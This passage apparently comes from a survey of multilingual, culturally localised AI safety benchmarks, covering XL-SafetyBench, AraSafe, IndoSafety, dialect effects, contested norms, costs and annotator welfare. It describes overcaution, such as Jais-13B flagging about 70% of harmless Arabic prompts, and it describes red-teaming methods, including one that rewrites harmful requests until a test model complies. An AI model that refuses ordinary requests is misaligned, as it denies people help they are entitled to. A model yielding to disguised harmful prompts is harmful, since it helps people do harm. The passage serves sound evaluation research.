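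SafetyBench shows how such a check can also favour a particular model. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 questions on which GPT-4 agreed with their human answer key and found 97 sound. They therefore rechecked only the questions on which GPT-4 and the key disagreed, correcting some and removing others. Any question on which both gave the same wrong answer stayed in and counted in GPT-4's favour. GPT-4 later came first, nearly nine points ahead of the next model on the Chinese questions. It might have come first anyway, but the procedure gave it an advantage of unknown size.

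Defenders of automatic generation can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Human-written tests have gaps too, and models can do most of the work while people correct it. LinguaSafe offers some support for this. Four models proposed a severity level for each prompt, and people revised it. On a sample of 500, the revised labels agreed closely with labels people had produced alone (alpha 0.89). Errors in machine translation may also matter less than their frequency suggests. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.19% to 11.15%.

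A more direct check is whether automatic and human-written prompts rank models in the same order. Neuwinger and colleagues ran four small models on their own 60-language test, on the human-written Aya Red-teaming, and on PolygloToxicityPrompts, which uses naturally occurring toxic text from the internet. Lower scores are safer, but each test has its own scale, so only the order of the models is comparable.

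| Model | Template pipeline | Aya Red-teaming | PolygloToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

The four models rank in the same order on the automatic test and the hand-written one. This is encouraging, although there are only four models and three of the Aya scores are almost equal. The order is different on the naturally occurring text, where the model that was safest on the other two tests comes last. This may be partly because that test measures whether a model produces toxic language, while the other two are mainly about harmful requests.

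Real conversations also contain different harms from translated prompts. The two most common categories in the translated part of PolyGuard were non-violent crimes and hate, while in the real conversations they were sex crimes and sexual content. Kumar and colleagues found that including the real conversations made their filters more robust across different kinds of data. Ning and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jain and colleagues, in which models produced much less toxic language in response to translated prompts than to text originally written in each language.

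None of these studies compares model-written prompts with prompts written by local people for the same language and the same list of behaviours. For now, the evidence supports automatic generation where English seeds already cover the harm, models handle the language well and native speakers check the results. The evidence is much weaker for harms specific to one place, such as the Korean rental-deposit fraud.

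## Starting from local harms and local speech

To test for a harm like the Korean rental-deposit fraud, a team has to start from the country where it happens. The team lists local harms, gets prompts about them in the local language, and asks several native speakers to accept or reject each prompt. Teams differ mainly in how much of this work they give to a language model. For XL-SafetyBench, the test that includes the rental fraud, Choi and colleagues had models propose and write nearly everything and had people make the final choices. Other teams have people write the prompts, which adds knowledge a model may lack but also the writers' own habits and blind spots.

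### How XL-SafetyBench picks its harms

XL-SafetyBench contains 5,500 items for the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It uses one language per country (Hindi for India, for example) and has 450 attack prompts and 100 everyday requests with a hidden cultural mistake for each.

The attack prompts fall into five categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict, and politics and misinformation. Each category has five subcategories that are the same everywhere, such as voice phishing, and five that are specific to the country, such as a French method of smuggling drugs in fast cars. That makes 25 shared and 25 country-specific subcategories per country. The team fills them in three steps:

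1. A language model searches the web for the country's laws and social problems and proposes ten harms per category. A second model checks them, and the two repeat this up to three times until seven pass. Two native speakers rate these, and the best five stay.
2. For every subcategory, including the shared ones, a model writes 16 plain requests that mention local banks, apps or legal terms. Another model keeps the best four, and the native speakers choose three. This gives 150 requests per country.
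3. A model rewrites each request to disguise its purpose and keeps trying until a test model gives in. The team does this with three test models and keeps one successful version for each, which gives 450 attack prompts.

In these steps, the native speakers could reject bad suggestions but could not add missing ones. A fraud that victims discuss only in private chats would be hard to find through a web search, even if an Indonesian reviewer knew about it well.

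Twenty reviewers, two per country, checked the items, and ten of them were co-authors of the paper. All had lived in the country for at least 15 years, had a degree, and knew a relevant field such as law or linguistics. A "no" from either reviewer on a basic question, such as whether a native speaker might plausibly write the request, removed the item. The pairs gave the same answer to such questions 93% to 98% of the time. They agreed much less (kappa about 0.5) on how specific a harm was to the country or how much offence a mistake would cause. Choi and colleagues therefore averaged the two reviewers' rankings, so an item could stay in even if one reviewer ranked it low.

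Models found country-specific harms barely harder to refuse than shared ones. Ten leading models, all since superseded, gave unsafe answers to 45.3% of the country-specific prompts and 44.2% of the shared ones. Choi and colleagues point out that the shared prompts also contain local details. The disguising step probably narrowed the gap too, because every prompt in both groups had already got past a test model. A better reason to include local harms is that they cover risks a shared set could miss, such as the rental fraud.

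The disguising step also makes it harder to compare developers. All three test models came from OpenAI or Google, so the selected prompts may work unusually well on those companies' later models. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 43.4%, compared with 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of test models can't fully explain these differences, because Mistral Large 3 gave unsafe answers to 98.8% of the prompts even though no Mistral model was used to select them.

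### Refusals, irrelevant answers and missed taboos

Alongside the attack success rate, Choi and colleagues report non-engagement (irrelevant or incoherent answers) as a separate share of the attack prompts. The remaining answers are proper refusals. A third measure covers the everyday requests:

Cultural sensitivity rate = relevant answers that notice the cultural mistake ÷ all relevant answers to the everyday requests

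This measure excludes irrelevant answers, so that a model is not penalized for cultural ignorance when it failed to understand the request.

The team also tested 27 local models, each built for one of the countries or its language. The table shows how much five of them differed in the reasons for their attack success rates.

| Local model | Country | Attack success | Non-engagement | Proper refusal |
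|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 had a lower attack success rate than Sarvam, but it refused only 3.1% of the attacks, and most of its other answers made no sense or were irrelevant. An Indian company that compared the two models only on attack success would choose Param2. Yet Param2 might well become more dangerous if its developers improved its Hindi and changed nothing else.

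Across the 27 local models, attack success and non-engagement have a correlation of −0.81, so models with fewer unsafe answers tend to have more irrelevant ones. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because an answer can't be both unsafe and irrelevant. A model that gives irrelevant answers to 70% of prompts can't have an attack success rate above 30%. The results for individual models are better evidence. Of the seven local models with attack success below 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than refusals, and two of those four scored near chance on a general knowledge test. CroissantLLM's figures are less certain because the team excluded 100 of its 450 answers, mostly where the prompt was too long for the model. The ten leading models rarely gave irrelevant answers.

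For the cultural part, a model proposed taboos and legal risks, and the reviewers kept 20 per country. In France, for instance, chrysanthemums are flowers for the dead, so they make a poor thank-you present. In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw away bread. Each taboo appears in a short message whose writer is about to break it without realising, and then as a small detail in five longer requests. Someone might ask for a full cleaning schedule after a party in Ankara and mention in passing that the leftover bread will go in the bin.

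On average, the ten leading models noticed the problem in 83.2% of the short messages and 49.9% of the longer requests. All ten did worse on the longer requests, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 84.9% and 83.9% on the short messages, but 64.4% and 25.4% on the longer requests. A quiz about taboos would have given them similar scores. Some of the drop may be unrelated to culture, since a model working on a long task may overlook any small detail. Choi and colleagues accept that length and framing could both play a part. Hiding an ordinary mistake, such as an impossible date, in the same requests would help to separate cultural failures from general oversights.

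Models recognised taboos about gifts, colours and numbers least often, at 31.5%, compared with 56.3% for legal risks. This fits the team's suggestion that training text covers written laws better than unwritten customs. Local models did far worse than the leading ones. The best local model, EXAONE, detected 30% of the mistakes and most detected under 15%, so training on a country's language doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model that country's customs. Many of the local models are small, which probably explains part of the gap.

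### Asking people to write the prompts

*AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) relied much more on people. Over three months, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries typed more than 120,000 prompts into chatbots, on subjects including grammar, sport and religion. The team picked about 12,000 of these at random, and two people labelled each one as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm.

About 90% of the prompts are harmless, so the dataset has many ordinary requests for testing over-refusal. It has few prompts on some harms, with only 22 on misinformation and 29 on explicit content. Mubarak and colleagues also had GPT-4o write another 12,264 harmful prompts for training filters. The project was meant to collect natural Arabic, but it now has as much machine-written text as human-written text.

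The 110 participants came from eight countries, but 74 were from Egypt, 23 from Syria and 8 from Sudan. Algeria, Palestine, Tunisia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen had one person each. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Both labellers were Egyptian men, so their 97% agreement on whether prompts were harmful is little evidence of whether a Moroccan woman, for example, would have agreed with them. Mubarak and colleagues acknowledge that the Egyptian majority is a limitation and that people in a study may write less spontaneously than real users. Participants had a list of topics, and for the safety topic they deliberately wrote prompts to test the chatbots. *AraSafe* still calls the prompts natural, and so does *SalamahBench* (2026), a later Arabic test that reuses them.

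Choi and colleagues describe the Aya red-teaming data, for which people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and labelled each one "global" or "local". A tester can then see whether a model that refuses to help with phishing also refuses to help with a fraud that exists in only one country. But the label depends on what the writer knows about other countries. Someone who has lived in only one place may think that a scam found in many countries is local, or that a local one happens everywhere.

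In late 2024, Singapore's government ran a red-teaming challenge, an organised attempt to provoke bad answers from chatbots. Over 350 participants from nine countries held live conversations with the chatbots in English and in Asian languages, looking for stereotypes in the answers. A participant who got an evasive answer could rephrase the question or push further, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't allow. But each follow-up responds to what one model has just written, so it may make no sense when sent to another.

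Prompts can also be about everyday right and wrong. *BengaliMoralBench* (Ridoy, Wasi and Tonmoy, 2025) contains 3,000 one-sentence descriptions of behaviour, half ethical and half unethical, written by 30 native Bengali speakers in Bangladesh. Focus groups with nine of the writers, from villages and cities, chose the 50 subjects, which include rickshaw fares, manners during power cuts, and dowry. The writers checked each other's sentences in pairs, and senior reviewers checked a fifth of them.

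The models had to classify each sentence. Google's Gemma 2 (9B) got 91% right on everyday common sense, while the smallest models did little better than guessing. The paper puts human accuracy at 100%, but this is true by definition because people supplied the answer key. Classifying behaviour correctly also doesn't show that a model will act well, since it could call a dowry demand unethical and still help a user write one. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of manners in Bangladeshi conversation, similarly criticises BengaliMoralBench for testing abstract values and largely ignoring how people put norms into practice when they talk.

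Prompts by native writers can be easier for models to judge than translated ones. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked people from seven South-East Asian countries to suggest a total of 1,338 cultural topics and write safe and unsafe prompts about them. The team then scored guardrails and general models out of 100 on how well they ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. In the South-East Asian languages, GPT-4o scored 92.3 on prompts that people had translated from English datasets and edited, and 98.1 on the native ones. Llama Guard 3 (8B) scored 90.4 and 95.7. This may be because writers who have to produce both a safe and an unsafe prompt about the same topic, such as a festival, make the difference too obvious.

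GPT-4o's score dropped to 59.7 on template-generated prompts based on lists of things people should not do in each country. Native speakers often disagreed about whether these prompts were harmful, which makes any answer key debatable. This kind of score also tends to fall when harmful items are scarce, so the three results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a drop of almost 40 points suggests that disputed local subjects are much harder for a filter than local subjects in general.

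### Dialect, slang and mixed languages

Native speakers don't necessarily write a test the way they talk. Mubarak and colleagues asked participants to use their own dialects as well as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and schoolbooks. But a dialect detector classed 84% of the prompts as standard Arabic, and a manual check of 500 prompts put the share at roughly 90%. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present 2,951 prompts written by native speakers in standard Albanian in *AlbanianLLMSafety*. They acknowledge that the prompts don't systematically represent slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk, and that the test may underestimate the risk because people often express harmful ideas informally.

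One solution is to ask writers for prompts in specific dialects. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), teams spent six weeks writing harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Palestinian, Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. The dataset contains 21,066 prompts. According to *ArGuard Shared Task* (2026), a competition that uses these prompts and part of AraSafe, the labellers agreed closely on what was safe (kappa 0.88). One limitation is that the Syrian team also handled the Palestinian prompts. Another is that the dataset has no Gulf dialect, although Gulf states have built several of the best-known Arabic models.

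*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dialect changes a model's behaviour, using parallel versions of 500 prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from five of the ten models tested.

| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
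| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

Eight of the ten models were less safe in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, one was the same, and Sailor2 was safer. Most of the differences were small, and GPT-4o's was only four prompts out of 500. The regional languages made a bigger difference for some models. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers two and a half times as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian.

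The test may understate the effect of real slang because its colloquial prompts weren't based on how young people in Jakarta type. GPT-4o rewrote formal prompts in colloquial language, Google Translate produced the regional versions, and native speakers then corrected both. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own.

Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 on 2,014 other prompts from the project, each with a safe answer, all in formal Indonesian. Its unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian, from 164 to 29 in colloquial Indonesian, from 196 to 45 in Javanese, and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. So developers may need dialect prompts more for testing than for training, at least when the languages are closely related. But the dataset has no harmless prompts for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing harmless requests too.

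*Lost in Localization* (2025), the paper on RabakBench, reports F1 scores for how well Amazon's commercial guardrail detects harm in Singlish, Singapore's everyday mixed English. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guardrail misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Amazon's scored 71.2 on hate, 65.0 on sexual content and 56.2 on violence, but only 29.8 on insults, 28.5 on misconduct and 27.2 on self-harm. If it never flagged harmless text, a score of 27.2 would mean it caught about one self-harm message in six. Tasawong and colleagues point out that RabakBench's text comes from online forums, where people talk to each other, so the guardrail might do better or worse on messages to a chatbot.

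Models also do poorly in Tamil, another of Singapore's languages. In Tasawong and colleagues' own tests, Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores in every comparison. Averaged over all the models and the seven South-East Asian languages, scores were 5 to 6 points lower than for the same text in English.

AraSafe has enough ordinary prompts to show that a filter can also fail by blocking harmless text. Mubarak and colleagues asked several models to label the prompts. Their accuracy and recall figures imply that Jais-13B, a model built for Arabic, caught about 94% of the harmful prompts but also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o flagged only about 2% of the harmless prompts but missed about 19% of the harmful ones. Jais often replied with a refusal instead of a label, and the researchers matched these refusals to categories by hand, so the 70% figure partly reflects a tendency to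 refuse. That tendency would also leave an Arabic speaker's ordinary questions unanswered.

Bengali speakers who mix English into their messages could run into the same problem. Testers need harmless prompts written in that mixture to find out, and very few safety datasets contain any.

### Whose norms count

Projects that have native speakers write and judge prompts must decide which native speakers to include. Ridoy and colleagues required at least ten years of continuous residence in Bangladesh and two Bangladeshi parents. This excludes people who know the country only from a distance, but also the many Bengali speakers in the Indian state of West Bengal. Even within Bangladesh, a Bengali speaker's word for water, *jol* or *pani*, often shows whether they are from a Hindu or a Muslim family. Ridoy and colleagues warn that someone could use their dataset to train models that reinforce majority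 norms at the expense of marginalised people.

In BengaliMoralBench's pilot, agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.61 to 0.87 after workshops and clearer guidelines taught the writers to distinguish unethical behaviour from behaviour that people merely frown on. Ridoy and colleagues can fairly reply that without a shared definition, much of the disagreement would have been about words. But the workshops may also have persuaded people with unusual views to label as the majority did, and we can't tell from the final kappa how much this contributed to the rise.

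Tasawong and colleagues kept some of the disagreement between annotators. Four people labelled each item in the part of the dataset about things not to do, and the researchers marked an item "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. Their example is criticism of Thailand's royal family. It is legal, unlike insulting the family, but some Thais find it inappropriate.

Existing filters can only label text "safe" or "harmful", so the team counted "sensitive" prompts as safe and "sensitive" answers as harmful. A filter would therefore be scored as correct for letting through a question critical of the monarchy, but wrong for letting through a similarly critical answer. The team also published results without the sensitive items, but a company that runs a filter in Thailand has to either block such items or let them through.

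The disputes are sharper when local law conflicts with human rights. A student from Papua, the easternmost part of Indonesia, might ask a chatbot to help with an essay supporting Papuan independence. Azmi and colleagues count any answer that encourages or supports separatism as harmful and expect the model to refuse, so a model that helped would probably fail their test. In 2005 an Indonesian court sentenced the Papuan activist Filep Karma to 15 years in prison after he raised an independence flag, and a United Nations working group later found his detention arbitrary. A human rights lawyer would say that refusing harms the student.

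There are practical reasons for Azmi and colleagues' rule. A company that operates in Indonesia has to obey Indonesian law, and the country has a history of armed separatist conflict, so inflammatory text could contribute to deaths. Many people also object to foreign developers making such decisions. Ridoy and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on Western norms can impose them on everyone else, which they call a form of cultural imperialism. A developer in California overruling Indonesian reviewers could be another example.

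The lawyer could reply that free expression is not just a Californian idea, since Indonesia joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 2006, and that a Papuan student is as local as the reviewers. The lawyer seems right about a peaceful essay, but a call to attack a police post would be harmful by either standard. A dataset that labels both the essay and the call "separatism" can't show which of them a model refuses.

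Customs can conflict with local law too. Bangladesh bans dowry, yet many families still pay it. If a sentence describes a father who borrows money for his daughter's dowry, a reviewer might judge it by the law, the neighbours' expectations or the daughter's rights. The label "ethical" or "unethical" doesn't show which standard the reviewer used.

*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) judges each answer on politically disputed subjects twice, once from the government's viewpoint and once from the opposition's. Comparing the two results shows how much a model's safety score depends on the judge's politics. This method doesn't establish which answer a developer's model should give, and it leaves out the viewpoint of a religious minority that distrusts both sides.

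Choi and colleagues avoid part of the conflict in their legal items, which cover laws on blasphemy and insulting a monarch, among others. A model gets credit for warning the user about the risk, and it doesn't have to approve of the law or enforce it by refusing. This seems the better rule for most such cases, because someone who could be arrested for a post needs to know that, whatever the model's developer thinks of the law. Too many warnings could still discourage legal criticism, and a model that treated every remark about the Thai monarchy as a possible crime would misinform its users.

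Stereotypes can enter the data at several points. When a model searches the web for a country's taboos, it may well find those that travel guides repeat, including some that few people still observe. Choi and colleagues had their reviewers give low ratings to customs that had died out, which should remove the worst of these. But the reviewers, two graduates per country, may not know what people in a distant province do, and the team acknowledges that they may not represent every perspective.

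Adapting prompts can also add stereotypes. When Azmi and colleagues localised English prompts for Indonesia, they replaced Africans with Papuans in some of them. Papuans do face prejudice in Indonesia, and testers need to know whether a model repeats it. But the adapted prompts still express the prejudice an English-speaking writer had in mind, and Indonesians who dislike Papuans may say quite different things about them.

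A test's answer key can also narrow how a model represents a culture. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), which tests models on images of Bengali culture, accepts only one interpretation of each item and warns that treating these interpretations as complete could reinforce narrow ideas of the culture. A test needs answers that a grader can mark, but a developer who trains a model to score well on such a key could end up with a chatbot that tells every Bengali user the same thing about their wedding customs, even those whose families do things differently.

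## Why a good dataset takes so much time and money

Most of the cost of a good safety dataset is the time of people who know the language and understand the harms it covers. Having a model write the prompts saves some of that time, but people still have to check the results. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had xAI's Grok 3 write English prompts for ten African languages, about 2,000 for each, with every prompt set in a country where people speak the language. Three native speakers judged whether each prompt was safe, and three assigned it to a harm category with help from a coordinator. That makes about 12,000 judgements per language, and reviewers then checked the translations.

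### Finding the people

For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages and labelled them hateful, abusive or neutral. Researchers often hire annotators on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they can't find any for African languages there, so the team recruited and trained 78 native speakers itself, with a lead for each language to control quality. At least three people labelled each tweet, producing more than 270,000 labels. Mustafa and Wu report that the project needed more than 20 institutions and money from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm.

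Finding the tweets was hard too. Twitter's data service recognised only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keyword, location and username. It asked native speakers for hateful or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. Some of these keywords also matched harmless tweets. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Most of the Hausa tweets in a first sample were harmless, so for Hausa and several other languages, annotators did an extra round to pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. Even so, only 150 of the nearly 4,900 tweets in the finished Yoruba set are hateful.

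Judging some harms also requires professional knowledge. MLCommons brought in a group from Stanford's medical school to judge answers about suicide and self-harm. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that an average annotator may miss what a psychiatrist would notice. A team filling the gap in Hausa self-harm prompts would need Hausa speakers with similar training.

Screening narrows the choice further. The 50 people Tasawong and colleagues hired for SEA-SafeguardBench were all students at a leading South-East Asian university that requires good English. They also had to pass a trial round, and the team paid everyone who took part, including those who failed. The group included 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers. Requiring good English makes sense when people have to compare translations, but it excludes many of those who know best how people talk in a village or a market.

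### Two months for 2,000 Hindi prompts

In 2024 MLCommons commissioned Tattle, an Indian organisation that studies online abuse, to produce Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how 24 experts, including journalists, social workers and psychologists, met online for six workshops of 60 to 90 minutes. The project took two months. Most of the experts had worked with Tattle before, and a team without those contacts would probably have needed much longer.

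The group had to agree on what counted as a sex-related crime before anyone could write prompts about it. Indian law doesn't treat marital rape as a crime, and it defines rape as something a man does to a woman. Tattle told the experts to include any act they believed was a crime in India or should be. Under MLCommons' rules, factual answers about a crime were safe, but the experts pointed out that some facts are illegal to reveal in India, such as the identity of a rape victim or the sex of an unborn child. The group therefore added prompts that ask for such facts.

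The experts wrote 852 of the roughly 2,000 prompts in full. Tattle's staff produced most of the others from stereotypes and sentence templates that came up in the workshops, and a language model generated a few. A staff member checked that every prompt fitted its category, but the project had no time or money for the experts to review each other's work. Tattle suggests that an odd number of experts should review each prompt in a longer project, presumably to avoid ties.

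The experts' knowledge still made a clear difference. MLCommons had shown Tattle some Hindi prompts from another supplier. Several of the prompts about hate were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, which is not the main kind in India, and the Hindi was too formal. Tattle's own prompts about hate most often involve religion, women, LGBT people and caste.

### What RTP-LX paid for

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, give some of the most detailed pay figures for this kind of work. Their dataset tests whether models recognise toxic language in 28 languages and has about 1,100 prompts in each. Most are openings of sentences from Reddit, an American discussion site. One professional per language transcreated them, replacing George Washington with Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French, for example. These professionals earned 19 to 54 US dollars an hour, depending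 on location and seniority.

For each language, the team also wanted 50 to 100 prompts that contained no swearing but would offend a native speaker and be hard to translate into English. These were so difficult to find that the team took some from existing datasets for Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

Three other people, paid $10 to $46.50 an hour, then scored every prompt for eight kinds of harm. For 1,100 prompts, that is 26,400 scores per language. They also scored a toxic and a harmless ending for the prompts, so the total is higher.

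### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants 100 prompts for each of 12 harms in ten languages. Assume for illustration that each prompt takes 15 minutes to write and that each of its two reviews takes five minutes.

10 languages × 12 harms × 100 prompts = 12,000 prompts

12,000 prompts × 25 minutes = 5,000 hours

5,000 hours × $19 to $54 = $95,000 to $270,000

Two other projects suggest that 25 minutes is reasonable, if a little high. If each of Tattle's experts attended between three and six workshops, they spent 72 to 216 hours in total, or 5 to 15 minutes for each prompt they wrote in full. This estimate excludes the work of Tattle's staff and any second opinion. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well models find relevant documents, reports that people took ten minutes to annotate a question and four to check it. Two checks would bring the total to 18 minutes, although the questions were not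 about safety.

The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

| Illustrative assumption | Prompts written | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 12,000 | 5,000 | $95,000–270,000 |
| Reviewers earn RTP-LX's lower annotator rates | 12,000 | 5,000 | $77,000–255,000 |
| Each prompt takes 18 minutes | 12,000 | 3,600 | $68,400–194,400 |
| Reviewers reject a fifth of the prompts | 15,000 | 6,250 | $118,750–337,500 |
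| The team also writes a separate practice set of the same size | 24,000 | 10,000 | $190,000–540,000 |

The last row is realistic because MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, to allow for its practice test.

These totals leave out recruitment, managers, lawyers, counselling and the work of settling disagreements. If the two reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the 12,000 prompts and a third person spent five minutes on each, that would add 200 hours. This is a small addition, but it would be enough only if a third opinion settled each disagreement. In AfriHate, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for Zulu and Kinyarwanda but only 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya, even though four people labelled each tweet in the last two. A majority vote produces a label in most such cases, but the label may be unreliable.

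The totals also exclude grading the answers, which must be repeated for each new model. For *TukaBench*, a test in African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers check each of 1,500 answers, which took 4,500 judgements for only 50 prompts. The researchers say this made testing substantially more expensive than in languages with plenty of text. If three people each graded one model's answers to all 12,000 prompts, at two minutes per answer, the grading would add 1,200 hours of work.

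*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding synthetic and translated prompts to a smaller number from people, because relying on people alone is often expensive. That is sensible, and a university department in Dhaka or Accra probably couldn't afford even the basic plan. But expense can't fully explain why large AI companies have so few good tests in other languages, since those that spend billions of dollars a year on data centres could afford the plan many times over.

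### Why a hundred prompts are too few

A cheaper dataset would have fewer prompts, but its results would be less certain. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 out of 100 prompts. Statisticians usually report a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Very small sets give even less precise estimates. A model that gave unsafe answers to a quarter of all privacy requests would still have about a 6% chance of answering all ten privacy requests in SomaliBench Eval safely.

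Comparing two languages takes even more prompts, because both results are uncertain. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 10% in English and 15% in Bengali. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many prompts in each language:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

With only 100 prompts in each language, the tester would miss the difference about four times out of five and might report that the model was equally safe in both, even though Bengali speakers would get 50% more unsafe answers than English speakers.

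The basic plan has 1,200 prompts per language, which is enough for an overall comparison but not for comparing a single harm, such as fraud. With 680 prompts for every harm in every language, the team would write 81,600 prompts. On the same assumptions, that would take 34,000 hours and cost about $650,000 to $1.8 million.

If both languages use versions of the same prompts, the tester can compare the answers pair by pair, which usually takes fewer prompts. A team could also write 680 prompts for the three or four harms that matter most in a country and fewer for the rest.

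Copying a template many times is a much less useful way to reach 680 prompts, because the formulas assume that the prompts are independent. About 40% of Tattle's hate prompts came from templates. If a model refuses one prompt from a template, it will probably refuse most of the others, so a tester learns less from a hundred of them than from a hundred prompts written by different people. Templates are better for finding out whether a model treats one group worse than another.

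### The strain on the people who do the work

Writers and reviewers spend hours reading and thinking about abuse. Tattle chose people who belonged to groups often targeted by hate, or who worked with them, because they knew the subject best, but this also meant the work was likely to be especially painful for them. Participants told Tattle that the workshops were emotionally taxing, particularly the three about sex-related crimes, held within 12 days. Tattle had set aside money for counselling, which some participants used.

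Other projects offer less. de Wynter and colleagues asked their staff to take breaks. Choi and colleagues warned people in advance about hate speech and references to self-harm, and let them withdraw without penalty. Muhammad and colleagues also let annotators quit at any time. This freedom is less useful to annotators paid by the item, because they lose income when they stop.

A project needs spare annotators in case some withdraw. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which trains filters for South-East Asian languages, had only two Thai and two Filipino annotators. If one annotator in either pair had dropped out, the other would have had nobody to check their work.

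Shorter days help but lengthen the project. *MRMR* advised its annotators to do no more than ten questions a day, though its questions weren't about abuse. At that pace, one person would need 120 working days to write the 1,200 prompts for one language in the basic plan. Four people could finish in six weeks, if the team could recruit that many. Tattle's experience suggests that squeezing the work into a few days to save on management would be a false economy, since the short gaps between workshops also left less time to learn from one before the next.

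### Biology, weapons and hacking

Tests about biological weapons or advanced hacking are the hardest to build in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum says these tests should measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. An answer that repeats the first page of a web search adds little, while one that corrects a mistake in an experiment might add a lot. To tell the difference in Amharic, a grader has to know both the science and what someone could already find in Amharic, and very few people know both.

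Teams can pair a biologist with a native speaker, but then two people have to see each prompt, and many of these prompts are information hazards that could help someone do harm if they got out. The Forum warns that every extra translator, machine translation service and annotation website is another way a prompt might leak. Teams therefore can't safely paste such prompts into an online translator.

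Export controls further restrict who can do the work. The Forum names two sets of American rules that can limit who sees technical material, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled information to a foreign national can count as an export, even within the United States. A native speaker of Amharic who grew up in Ethiopia may well be a foreign national, so the person best able to judge the language may need a licence to read the prompt. Lawyers have to check the rules for each country, which takes time even when they conclude that access is allowed.

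The Forum suggests that governments' AI safety institutes could bring suitable experts together and provide secure places to work. This seems more practical than asking each company to find and vet its own experts, such as virologists who speak Amharic, but it would do little for languages spoken only in countries without such an institute.

No test can cover 7,000 languages in this depth, so the Forum proposes full tests for a few priority languages and basic tests for a larger group. It recommends wider coverage for attack prompts, since an attacker can translate a request into a language they don't speak. But an attacker who can't read the answer has to translate it back and may get garbled instructions, so a failure in a language with very few speakers isn't always as dangerous as it looks.

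### Leaks, secrecy and renewal

Once prompts are public, they can end up in training data, even if nobody means to cheat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such leaks are harder to detect across languages. Most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so a model that has seen the English prompts may have an advantage on an unpublished Hindi version.

de Wynter and colleagues put a password on RTP-LX to keep out programs that collect text from the web, while leaving the data open to people who want it. They accept that this can't guarantee that nobody will train on it, since anyone with the password can post a copy elsewhere.

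Keeping a test's prompts secret protects it better, but outsiders then can't check them. Tattle saw that another supplier's Hindi prompts were about American prejudices, but it could do so only because MLCommons showed it a sample. If the prompts had stayed secret, a model could have earned a good Hindi score on questions that few Indians would ask. Small research groups also depend on open data, because they can't afford to make their own.

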